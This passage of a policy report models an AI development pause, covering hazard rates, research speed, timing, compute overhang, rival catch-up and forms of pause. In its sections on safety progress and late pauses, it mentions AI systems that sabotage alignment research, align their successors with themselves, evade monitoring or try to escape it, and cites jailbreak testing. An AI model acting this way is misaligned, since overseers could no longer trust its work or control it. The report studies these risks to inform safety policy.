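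The length of the delay in the original example is also unclear. The AI Futures Project says that a 40 percent risk divided among three companies averages roughly 1 percent a month for each. The average is 0.95 percent if the risk accumulates over the original eighteen months, but 0.57 percent over the thirty months in Gan's version (own calculations). The group may have rounded up, or it may have assumed a shorter delay, in which case more of the improvement would have to come from precautions.

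The fit also has an error in the other direction. Gan places the whole pause at the beginning, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth least, so a year of research with more capable models might achieve more than the fit implies.

Even less evidence supports Binder's rate. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* assumes the 10 percent rate to give a feel for what level of risk might be acceptable. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because Binder's could describe ordinary research over many years, while Gan's describes one year in which AI has already automated software engineering. Someone who expects a pause to start well before that point has little reason to use Gan's figure.

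### What would change the rate during a pause

A pause frees computing power, and some of it could go to safety research. At full speed in Gan's scenario, companies use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. If safety's share changes to s, its speed of learning, compared with normal, becomes:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can learn a lot by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so each increase helps less than the one before. Giving safety all the computing power multiplies its share by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

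The next table shows how this would affect a 12-month pause that starts from the 75 percent risk. The learning speeds are Gan's, and the other two columns are our own calculations.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Learning speed | Later hazard removed | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to customers | 0.5 | 40 percent | 57 percent |
| Safety keeps its usual 5 percent | 1 | 64 percent | 40 percent |
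| Safety also gets the 50 percent from capability research | 2.2 | 89 percent | 15 percent |
| Everything goes to safety | 2.7 | 94 percent | 9 percent |

Most of the possible reduction in risk comes from moving the capability researchers' computing power to safety work. Also moving the customers' share would lower the risk by only another 6 points, and the companies would lose all their revenue.

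Both the square root and the one-half are illustrative. If all safety learning needed dedicated computing power, a pause in which all computing power went to customers would slightly raise the risk, to about 76 percent, because existing models would keep running while nobody learned more about safety (own calculation). So the case for the AI Futures Project's simplest option, a full pause with all computing power used to serve customers, depends on how much researchers can learn without large experiments, which probably varies by field. The group notes that some safety research needs a lot of computing power for experiments, and that some safety measures, such as monitoring, need it whenever a model is running.

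Knowledge gained during a pause also has to apply to later systems. A technique that makes today's models honest may fail on a stronger model that reasons differently, and researchers can't test it on a model that doesn't exist yet. If only half of the protection from a 12-month pause carried over, the risk in Gan's example would fall to 57 percent instead of 40 (own calculation).

Safety research on stronger models is more likely to apply to the systems that will eventually be dangerous, because stronger models resemble those systems more closely. Stronger models could also do more of the research themselves. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason that time late in development is more valuable than time at the start. A pause that begins early gives up some of this advantage. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years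 ago. Gan sees this as grounds for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could rely on.

If AI help doubled the speed of safety research, six months would achieve what otherwise takes a year. But the help is only useful if people can trust it. The AI Futures Project worries that sufficiently capable AI systems could sabotage the research they are supposed to assist and align their successors with themselves. Researchers could then appear to make rapid progress without lowering the launch risk. How much AI can raise r therefore depends partly on how well people can oversee it.

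### Whether safety is keeping up with capability

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In December 2025, the UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that companies' safeguards on their models had improved. Testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. But every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way.

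This is real progress, but it doesn't mean the danger has fallen 40-fold, because a determined attacker can spend several hours. These safeguards are also meant mainly to stop people from misusing a model, and they protect much less against a model that pursues its own goals.

Research on oversight is more discouraging. In May 2026, UK AISI examined how people audit AI systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the resulting report, which drew on 25 expert interviews and described several ways this oversight could get worse as AI systems become more capable.

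By December, some of the deterioration had begun. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Pre-release tests of new models indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind this finding, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated. Developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that the systems sometimes don't.

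These tests compare successive models, so they show what happens when safety and capability advance together. During a pause in training, capability would stay roughly where it was and safety research could catch up. The findings are therefore better evidence that launch risk is high than that safety research is unproductive (a low r), and a high launch risk makes a pause more valuable.

They do give one reason to expect a lower r in future. If researchers can't follow what an AI system is doing, it will be harder to tell whether a safety technique has worked, and riskier to let AI systems do the research. Pausing before monitoring gets much worse would avoid some of this problem, but researchers would have to work with weaker models.

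### The dispute over what a pause would achieve

We can't determine r from surveys of how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, because someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still doubt that another year of research would help. For explicit forecasts of what extra time would achieve, we have to look to individual researchers. Two of them argued about this at length in the comments on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), a LessWrong post about people who want to speed up AI.

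Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at roughly 4 percent. He is very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. He thinks effective safety research needs feedback from new technology and its use in the real world, and that a pause would interrupt this feedback. He adds that the kind of theoretical research associated with LessWrong has done almost nothing to make existing systems safe. He also doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, though he admits he has said little to justify this.

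Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by "around 1/2 or maybe 1/3". In his proposal, the pause would start around when AI can automate all safety-related work. It would stop only improvements in general capability, so companies could keep finding new uses for their existing models.

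Greenblatt's case depends on his expectation that little safety work would happen without a pause. Once AI has fully automated AI research, people might have only a few more months to work on alignment before they had to hand the job over to AI systems. Perhaps 7 percent of the effort in those months would go to safety. A pause could replace those months with two years in which perhaps 70 percent of the effort went to safety, which is ten times the share for about ten times as long. Earlier research would still help, but much of it might not transfer to the new systems.

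This is a good answer to Barnett's point about feedback, at least if AI progress is as fast as Greenblatt fears. When each generation of models lasts only weeks or months, nobody has time to learn from one before the next arrives. A pause could restore the feedback that Barnett wants to preserve. Barnett's criticism of theoretical research also barely applies to a pause in which researchers experiment on the most capable models available. Greenblatt even uses that criticism to support his own argument, because the less one expects from work done in advance, the larger the share of useful work that must happen once those models exist.

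Barnett's objection is stronger against an early pause, or one that also halts deployment, because researchers would be working on systems unlike the ones that eventually matter. A pause could also greatly increase the amount of safety work without that work succeeding. To argue that it would succeed, Greenblatt relies on a general expectation that much more effort on a problem helps.

Greenblatt's forecast is nevertheless fairly cautious. Cutting the risk by a third to a half in two years means removing about 18 to 29 percent of it a year, above Binder's rate and far below Gan's. In Gan's model, two years of research with ten times the usual share of computing power would remove about 99 percent of later hazard. If takeover risk starts at 30 percent, as Greenblatt believes, his forecast amounts to removing 37 to 54 percent of the hazard (own calculations).

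The gap arises largely because Gan's model assumes that research removes the same proportion of the remaining hazard every month. If research cannot remove part of the hazard, progress will slow well before little is left. In Jones's safety-spending model, for example, spending can remove at most half of the risk. A rate that fits the first year of a pause could therefore greatly overstate the benefit of the third or fourth. In another comment, Greenblatt guesses that a pause of up to five years would cut the risk by a factor of two, perhaps more. Halving the risk over the full five years means cutting it by only about 13 percent a year (own calculation).

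Barnett and Greenblatt roughly agree on the risk of extinction, which Greenblatt puts at around 6 percent. They disagree more about takeovers that leave people alive. Greenblatt considers a takeover roughly as bad for people now living as the deaths of three-fifths of them. Barnett is less troubled by the idea of AI systems replacing humanity in the long run, because he thinks their preferences would probably have moral value too.

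As a result, Greenblatt and Barnett would require very different rates of safety progress to justify a pause. Greenblatt calculates that, even counting only people alive today, a year's delay is justified if it removes about 2.5 percent of the takeover risk. If the risk is Barnett's 4 percent and only the lives of existing people count, safety work would have to remove about 15 percent of that risk in a year (own calculation). Binder's rate would be enough for Greenblatt but not for Barnett, while Greenblatt's own forecast of 18 to 29 percent would be enough for both.

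Part of the disagreement is about how much risk a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile. Taking everything into account, including the chance that some outside shock leads to worse governance of AI, Greenblatt would accept a year of delay to avoid about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. If deaths during the wait were the only downside, he would accept it for 0.002 points. Another participant, Oliver Habryka, guesses that society's threshold is closer to 0.01 points, and doubts that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. Barnett thinks the common-sense figure is closer to 1 point. If the risk at launch is 10 percent, safety work would have to remove a tenth of that risk each year to meet Barnett's standard, but only a thousandth to meet Habryka's (own calculations).

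Greenblatt's proposal is also conditional. He would slow development only as much as necessary to leave at least two and a half years between the full automation of AI research and AI far beyond human ability, so there would be no pause if progress would take that long anyway. He understands Barnett to think that a very fast transition is unlikely, so the two could accept the same rule and still disagree about whether it would ever be needed.

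## Deciding when the pause should start and how long it should last

Suppose a country can pause only once, for about a year, before a rival catches up. It could stop now, while its models are fairly safe, or wait until researchers have a nearly finished superintelligence to study. What researchers learn in an early pause can protect everything built afterwards, but they have to learn it from weaker systems.

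### The value of a month's delay

In Gan's model, a month's pause has two effects. Researchers gain knowledge that lowers all later hazard, while the models that already exist keep running and may cause a catastrophe during the month. The value of the month, v, is the hazard it removes minus the hazard it adds:

v = mA − w

- m is the monthly growth of safety knowledge during the pause. When safety research has its usual share of computing power, m is the fitted rate of 0.086, or 8.3 percent of later hazard a month.
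- A is the hazard still ahead: everything that would accumulate from this date until the end of the period, both from running models and from training stronger ones.
- w is the monthly state hazard of standing still with present models.

At the start of the same eighteen-month takeoff, the whole 75 percent risk lies ahead, so A is 1.386, while w is 0.00235. A one-month pause then reduces cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. If AI hazard were all that mattered, even very slow research would justify this pause, because it would only have to remove more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard a month (own calculation).

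For a pause of δ months, the hazard of standing still shrinks as knowledge grows. After u months it is w·e^(−mu), which adds up to w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m over the whole pause. All hazard after the pause is multiplied by e^(−mδ), which saves A(1 − e^(−mδ)). Subtracting the saving from the addition gives the exact result:

change in H = −[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] × v

The part in square brackets is the pause's effective length. It is shorter than δ because each successive month of research has less hazard left to reduce.

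If the computing power used for capability research goes to safety instead, m rises to 0.186 and v at the start rises to 0.255. A twelve-month pause then counts as 4.8 effective months and reduces cumulative hazard by about 4.8 × 0.255 = 1.23, from 1.386 to 0.16 (own calculations). This gives the 15 percent risk of catastrophe calculated earlier. The estimate assumes that development after the pause follows its original path a year late, but companies with more chips might catch up faster.

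The table applies the formula to a pause of this kind at different starting dates (own calculations from Gan's equations).

| Start of 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe before the pause | Hazard ahead removed per month, mA | Hazard of standing still, w | Value of a month, v | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 percent | 0.258 | 0.002 | 0.255 | 15 percent |
| Month 6 | 4 percent | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 19 percent |
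| Month 12 | 15 percent | 0.228 | 0.018 | 0.211 | 31 percent |
| Month 15 | 29 percent | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.143 | 50 percent |
| Month 17 | 52 percent | 0.123 | 0.183 | −0.060 | 81 percent |

Waiting six months to pause raises the total risk by only 4 points, but waiting until month 15 more than triples it. In this scenario, AI moves through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the hazard occurs. A pause at month 17 is worse than none because the existing models are by then so dangerous that another year of using them adds more risk than research removes. An extra month of this kind of pause starts to do more harm than good at month 16.7. That point comes at month 15.9 if safety keeps only its usual share of computing power, and at month 14.8 if all of it goes to customers.

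Safety research cannot undo the risk people have already run. By month 15 that risk is 29 percent, so even perfect safety research from then on could not bring the total risk below 29 percent.

### The case for pausing late

The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the takeoff is worth most, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Gan's model already includes the greater danger late in the takeoff, and there it favours early research, because there is more to gain from learning beforehand how to reduce a larger hazard. The help from more capable AI systems is a better argument for waiting, since it implies that m rises over time.

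Bostrom makes a similar argument with a model that has two main phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch. Researchers have to study its predecessors without knowing the final design, so he assumes they remove 5 or 10 percent of the launch risk a year. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely. Researchers can now test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems.

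The table shows how Bostrom divides Phase 2. The break-even risks come from the earlier formula, assuming a 3 percent discount rate and a life after launch that is twice as good as now. They leave out risk aversion, which he includes and which would lower them slightly (own calculations).

| Stage of Phase 2 | Length | Launch risk removed per year | Break-even risk at Bostrom's 2.5 percent death rate | Break-even risk at the actual 0.76 percent |
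|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent |
| 2b | 1 year | 25 percent | 12 percent | 7 percent |
| 2c | 5 years | 5 or 10 percent | 37 or 25 percent | 25 or 16 percent |
| 2d | No limit | 2 percent | 53 percent | 38 percent |

The break-even level now rises from stage to stage. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent when Phase 2 begins, and falls to 35 percent by the end of stage 2a and 26 percent by the end of 2b. If work then slows to 5 percent a year, the 26 percent risk is below the break-even level at Bostrom's death rate, so the best pause ends after 1.3 years. At the actual death rate, it would last about ten months longer (own calculations).

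Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's results end exactly when a stage does, because the benefit of waiting drops suddenly at that point. If the system already exists and stage 2c removes 5 percent of the risk a year, the best pause is 3.6 months for a launch risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 percent and 6.3 years for 80 percent. A long Phase 1 leaves less safety work to do during the pause. After twenty years in which safety work removed 10 percent of the risk a year, a pause of 3.6 months is enough even if the original risk was 99 percent. If the original risk was 1 percent, it is best not to pause in any of the eight scenarios.

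Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. If Phase 1 would normally last five years and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan in his model is to reach the required capability immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. He summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A reader of his LessWrong post compares it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible second.

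### What decides between early and late

The two models have surprisingly similar speeds for late research. Bostrom assumes a windfall that removes 70 percent of the risk a year, while Gan's fitted rate removes 64 percent of the hazard. The models differ more in when the danger arises.

In Bostrom's model, AI can cause extinction only at launch, so a finished system can wait safely while researchers study it. In terms of v = mA − w, the hazard ahead stays at its maximum until launch, and the hazard of standing still is close to zero. A late pause therefore loses nothing and benefits from better research.

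In Gan's scenario, by contrast, the final model still carries a state hazard of about 0.60 a month after all the safety research done at full speed. Keeping that model for one month would bring a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, and keeping it for the 3.6 months of Bostrom's first stage would bring about an 84 percent chance, even if researchers made progress at his windfall rate (own calculations).

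"Slow to berth" is therefore good advice only if developers can contain the finished system. Gan's figure is for a model in use, and an isolated prototype should be much safer. But the UK AI Security Institute has evidence that monitoring is getting harder, which is a reason not to rely on containment. A plan that speeds up Phase 1 also leaves less time to improve containment.

If much of the danger arises during development, the best date to start a pause depends on how research productivity changes and how much early knowledge remains useful. Gan compares two start dates for a pause of the same length. The later date is better only if its extra protection outweighs the protection lost by waiting plus any increase in the danger of pausing. The next table gives the results for a 12-month pause in which safety research also gets the capability researchers' computing power.

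| Research productivity by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that remains useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

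Tripling research productivity alone does not change the best time to start the pause. Losing half the early knowledge alone moves it by two months, for a gain of 0.03 percentage points. With both changes, research at month 9.2 provides about 39 percent more lasting protection than the same research at month 0, and only about 6 percent of the hazard has passed by then (own calculations). Waiting is then worthwhile, but it lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points. Losing half the early knowledge affects the final risk much more, roughly doubling it.

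A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. If it lasts 36 months and both changes apply, the best start is month 26.1, and the risk is 25 percent instead of 31 percent. Late research would also be worth more if the danger continued after the takeoff. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a highly capable AI still under control could help align its successors. If that assumption is wrong, A remains large at the end, and there is still a lot of danger for late research to reduce.

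The disagreement about when to start is smaller than it appears from these arguments. Month 0 in Gan's scenario is when AI can fully automate software engineering, and the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly that point. In August 2026, its members' median forecasts for full automation ranged from 2027 to 2030. Someone proposing to stop today would therefore consider Gan's "early" pause late.

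Gan's results are of little help in judging a pause before month 0. The hazard ahead would be just as large and the existing models would be safer, but researchers might learn less, and less of what they learned might apply to later systems. The AI Futures Project adds that an earlier start delays automated coding more than it lengthens the takeoff, which is a disadvantage if most of the danger lies in the takeoff.

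### How long to wait

In Gan's model, the best choice is either not to pause or to pause for the whole available lead. If early knowledge keeps its value, another month of research lowers the hazard during the pause and the hazard after it by the same proportion, so a pause worth starting is always worth continuing. Gan proves that intermediate lengths are never strictly best, even if some of that knowledge loses value.

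This result assumes that AI hazard is the only loss counted. If deaths or background risk also count, developers should end the pause when another month would reduce AI hazard by less than the losses it adds. The table shows the resulting lengths for a pause starting at month 0, with m = 0.186, an actual death rate of 0.76 percent a year and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year (own calculations).

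| Risk without a pause | Best length on the person-affecting view | Best length on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 33 months | 43 months |
| 20 percent | 23 months | 33 months |
| 10 percent | 19 months | 29 months |
| 1 percent | 6 months | 17 months |

The starting risk has a limited effect on how long the pause should last, because research this fast removes most of the risk within two years. If progress slowed after the first year, as in Bostrom's later stages, the gains from pausing could run out sooner. Only one of these pause lengths fits within a 12-month lead, so a country acting alone would usually have to resume development before it wanted to.

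Ordinary mortality also affects how long the pause should last. Bostrom considers cases where the annual death rate changes when Phase 2 begins, either doubling from 2.5 to 5 percent or falling to 1 in 1,400. He calculates the best pause for each case, assuming that the system already exists and that yearly progress in stage 2c is 5 percent.

| Launch risk | Mortality doubles | Mortality unchanged | Mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 | Same fall, with a 1.5 percent discount rate |
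|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20 percent | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50 percent | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80 percent | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

A fall in mortality makes waiting safer, so people can wait longer for the launch risk to fall. At a 3 percent discount rate the effect is often modest, because impatience for a better life then matters more than the risk of dying before it arrives. Halving the discount rate makes the best pauses much longer. Bostrom assumes too high a normal death rate, so the pauses he calculates for unchanged mortality are probably too short wherever a lower rate would lengthen them.

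Higher mortality calls for a shorter pause, but doubling the death rate Bostrom uses adds only about 0.2 percent a month to the risk of dying. The monthly risk from existing AI during a pause roughly equals that increase at the start of Gan's scenario and is nearly 300 times as large at the end (own calculation). The danger from existing AI could therefore limit a late pause far more than any plausible change in ordinary death rates.

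### Signs of a pause that is too early or too late

A pause has probably begun too early if researchers run out of useful experiments on the models they have, or if their techniques don't carry over to stronger ones. They can test for the second problem beforehand by developing a technique on an old model and trying it on a newer one. Bostrom warns that a premature pause might also look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. A commenter on Bostrom's post replies that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026. The AI Futures Project expects some benefits from starting early, since a first attempt sets a precedent and teaches regulators how to run a pause.

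The clearest sign that a pause is starting late is that existing models are already a major danger, for example because they sabotage safety research or try to escape monitoring. Developers should then withdraw the dangerous models as well as halt training. If they could safely return to the models of month 0, the value of a one-month pause at month 17 would rise from −0.06 to about 0.12 (own calculation). Withdrawal may no longer help if someone has stolen the models, and the AI Futures Project says that American companies' security is far from able to stop a determined government.

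A pause may also come too late because governments take too long to agree that it is time. The AI Futures Project worries that developers may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone accepts that AI has automated coding. Starting too late does more harm than starting too soon. Even in the version of Gan's scenario that most favours waiting, starting nine months before the best date raises the final risk from 27 to 30 percent, while starting six months after it raises the risk to about 41 percent (own calculation).

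## Checking whether the pause could itself raise the risk

A pause can make an AI catastrophe more likely. It keeps the world at a dangerous level of technology for longer, it may lead to a sudden rush when development resumes, and it may let a less careful developer take the lead. Any estimate of a pause's benefit has to subtract these added risks.

### When moving faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. At each level of technology, A, humanity faces a hazard δ(A) for as long as it stays there. Adding up over levels instead of years gives:

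H = ∫ δ(A) × (time spent per unit of progress at level A) dA

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level, and so halves H. If humanity has to spend 20 years in a stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent, but at twice the speed it is only 9.5 percent (own calculations). Faster progress gets people through a dangerous stage sooner, though it may also bring that stage forward and look reckless to those living through it. A pause during the stage lengthens their exposure. Concern for humanity's survival can therefore be a reason to hurry, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it usually is. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth can bring a safer period closer.

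The result holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed, and if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard in year t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard H is 2 and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, H grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero (own calculations).

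A well-designed AI pause breaks this second condition by holding back capabilities while safety research continues. The argument for speed, though strong against a pause that also stops safety research, is therefore much weaker against this kind.

Step hazard, the danger of each advance, needs separate treatment. If every advance carries a fixed risk, speed changes only the date of the danger. But the risk may rise more than proportionally with speed, for example because researchers have less time to examine each model before they build the next. Suppose the monthly step hazard grows with speed to the power z. Ignoring safety research, a small slowdown then lowers the total risk if:

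(z − 1) × step hazard per month > state hazard per month

This condition is the report's own derivation. If doubling the speed quadruples the step hazard (z = 2), slowing down helps only where step hazard is larger than state hazard. In Gan's scenario the two are equal at full speed, so slowing down from there would help only if z were above 2. Nobody has measured z. The AI Futures Project gives some reason to think it could be high. It expects that companies in a fast takeoff would struggle to keep risk low while new algorithms and much more capable models kept arriving.

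### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan tests several restrictions, assuming that safety research provides no protection. Without restrictions, the risk of catastrophe in this scenario is 75 percent. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, instead of the usual 50 percent, extends development from 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with models from 21 months earlier raises it by 16.8 points. The lag adds more risk because most of the extra time comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

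In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything from it. Computing power doubles every six months, so companies resume with four times as much and finish the remaining development in about 11 months instead of 18 (own calculation). The year of waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the early models are fairly safe, while moving faster through the later, more dangerous levels removes 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

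This is a weak argument for pausing because it treats a faster climb as an advantage. Gan acknowledges that the result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

The opposite worry is compute overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers are barred from training stronger models, progress could be explosive once the pause ends. Bostrom adds that people would have had less chance to get used to weaker AI systems. In his extreme case, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it.

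The danger grows quickly with the length of the pause. If computing power kept doubling every six months for five years, companies would have about a thousand times as much. Under Gan's equations, the 18-month climb would then take about one month (own calculations). The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder", and its plan for an international agreement proposes a mechanism for destroying it. The overhang could be smaller than this, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training.

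The table compares three ways of resuming after a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario. All figures are this report's own calculations from his equations, and the risk without a pause is 75 percent in all three cases.

| What safety research achieves | Resume with all computing power, step hazard proportional to speed | Resume with all computing power, doubling the speed quadruples step hazard | Resume at the original pace |
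|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 percent | 78 percent | 76 percent |
| Gan's fitted rate, with the usual share of computing power | 52 percent | 59 percent | 40 percent |
| The same, with the capability researchers' computing power added during the pause | 20 percent | 24 percent | 15 percent |

The overhang makes the pause harmful only in the top row. When safety research works, a sudden restart wastes part of the pause's benefit but still leaves the risk well below 75 percent. Resuming at the original pace preserves more of the benefit, because companies reach each dangerous level later and with more safety knowledge. A pause therefore needs rules for how development restarts, and those rules matter more the longer the pause lasts.

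### Losing the lead

Rivals may be a more serious problem. If a careful developer pauses and a less careful one overtakes it, the pause can increase the risk even if the safety research goes well. A simple estimate of the net reduction in risk is:

net reduction = g − q × d

Here g is the reduction in risk from safety work, q is the chance that the careful developer loses its lead because of the pause, and d is the extra risk if the less careful developer leads. Suppose a year's pause lowers a 20 percent launch risk by 2 percentage points, but has a 30 percent chance of losing the lead, which would add 10 points. The expected added risk is 3 points, so the pause raises the overall risk by 1 point. It would lower the risk only if the chance of losing the lead were below 20 percent. If the new leader also ignored the safety work, the pause would raise the risk by 1.6 points (own calculations).

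The chance q should include only cases in which the pause causes the loss. A developer that would have fallen behind anyway loses nothing extra by pausing.

Whether a higher launch risk justifies taking a bigger chance of losing the lead depends on how much risk a less careful rival would add. If the rival always adds 10 percentage points, the highest acceptable chance of losing the lead is 2 percent when the launch risk is 2 percent, and 80 percent when it is 80 percent. But if the rival multiplies the launch risk by 1.2, the highest acceptable chance is 50 percent in both cases (own calculations). A high estimate of AI risk therefore doesn't by itself answer the objection that a pause could let a less careful rival take the lead.

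The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. It expects China to take longer than that, about a year, to catch up during a halt, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American advances to copy. This slowing of China is the main reply to the worry about rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows what this estimate implies. Let u be the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research. Then:

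catch-up time / current lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time give u = 3.9, meaning about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying. If the same share applied to a four-month lead, the low end of the group's range, China would catch up in about eight months (own calculation). The 80 percent figure is only as reliable as the guesses about the lead and the catch-up time. If Chinese companies depend less on copying than this, a safe domestic pause would be shorter.

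Security can change these numbers. The AI Futures Project thinks a race to build stronger models might quickly give China the same capabilities, because American companies' security is weak. Slowing down while improving security could even leave America with a larger lead later. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

A leader that is overtaken during a pause can also still win the race. Gan considers a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then it can no longer copy and its own research is slow, so the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The outcome depends on how slow the follower's research is, and even a temporary lead could be dangerous if the follower used it for a decisive attack.

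### Why the form of a restriction matters in a race

With both countries racing, Gan's scenario has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world. A 12-month American pause, with computing power moved to safety research, lowers this to 29 percent, and a pause by both countries lowers it to 27. But some gentler-looking restrictions have the opposite effect:

| Restriction on the leader | Leader's own risk, ignoring the follower | Global risk with the follower racing |
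|---|---|---|
| None | 75 percent | 80 percent |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 65 percent | 97 percent |
| Limit on how new the models used for research can be | 68 percent | 87 percent |

The ceiling and the limit on research models slow the leader late in development. The follower can then catch up when both have highly dangerous systems. The early pause instead gives the follower time to catch up while its systems are still relatively safe.

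These figures assume that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe, perhaps by intervening against it. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 7 percent. The follower in the model does safety research at half the leader's rate, and if it also has to complete its own development, the risk is 79 percent.

Competition between companies raises a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each devote half their computing power to capability research. If one slows almost to a stop, the others cut their share only to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas a rule that slowed all three to that pace would lower it to 6 percent. One company's restraint still lowers the risk in this model, but the three companies are equally careful. If the most careful company slows,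 the rivals that take the lead may be more dangerous.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the political version of this danger, in which officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

### Three forms of pause and how each could fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also compares three forms of pause, each prone to different failures.

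| Form of pause | What is likely to end it | Likeliest failures |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses up its lead | A rival catches up | The pause is too short, or the developer misjudges its lead |
| A government imposes a moratorium | A change in policy or pressure from foreign rivals | Work moves abroad or to the military, and paperwork replaces safety work |
| Countries agree on a ban | Cheating or a joint decision to resume | Secret programmes, conflict over alleged cheating, intrusive enforcement, or a ban that never ends |

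Bostrom finds the first form relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. But it achieves the least when leads last only a few months. The developer might persuade a competitor that catches up to join the pause, but each additional competitor makes that harder.

A government can make a pause last longer, but exempting national security work from it could do serious damage. Military programmes may have less public oversight and weaker safety work, and they may make it more likely that a small group uses AI to seize power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it as a practical measure.

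An international ban could close the military loophole if it covered every frontier project. It would need inspections, which become more demanding over time. In Gan's scenario, a country that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader. If it resumes after two years of growth in computing power, it needs only 5.7 months. The other side then has much less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though the country's capabilities look unchanged.

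Governments would then have to pay for more inspections to deter cheating, and would refuse once the inspections cost more than the agreement was worth to them. In Gan's example, they reach this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the limit rises to 25.5 months. Gan chose the values behind these results for illustration, so the results are not forecasts, but they show that the AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause would need much cheaper inspections or a much more valuable agreement.

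Bostrom suggests that, in a close race, the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their largest AI data centres are idle. This would need much less enforcement than a general ban, although a country could still hide a smaller project.

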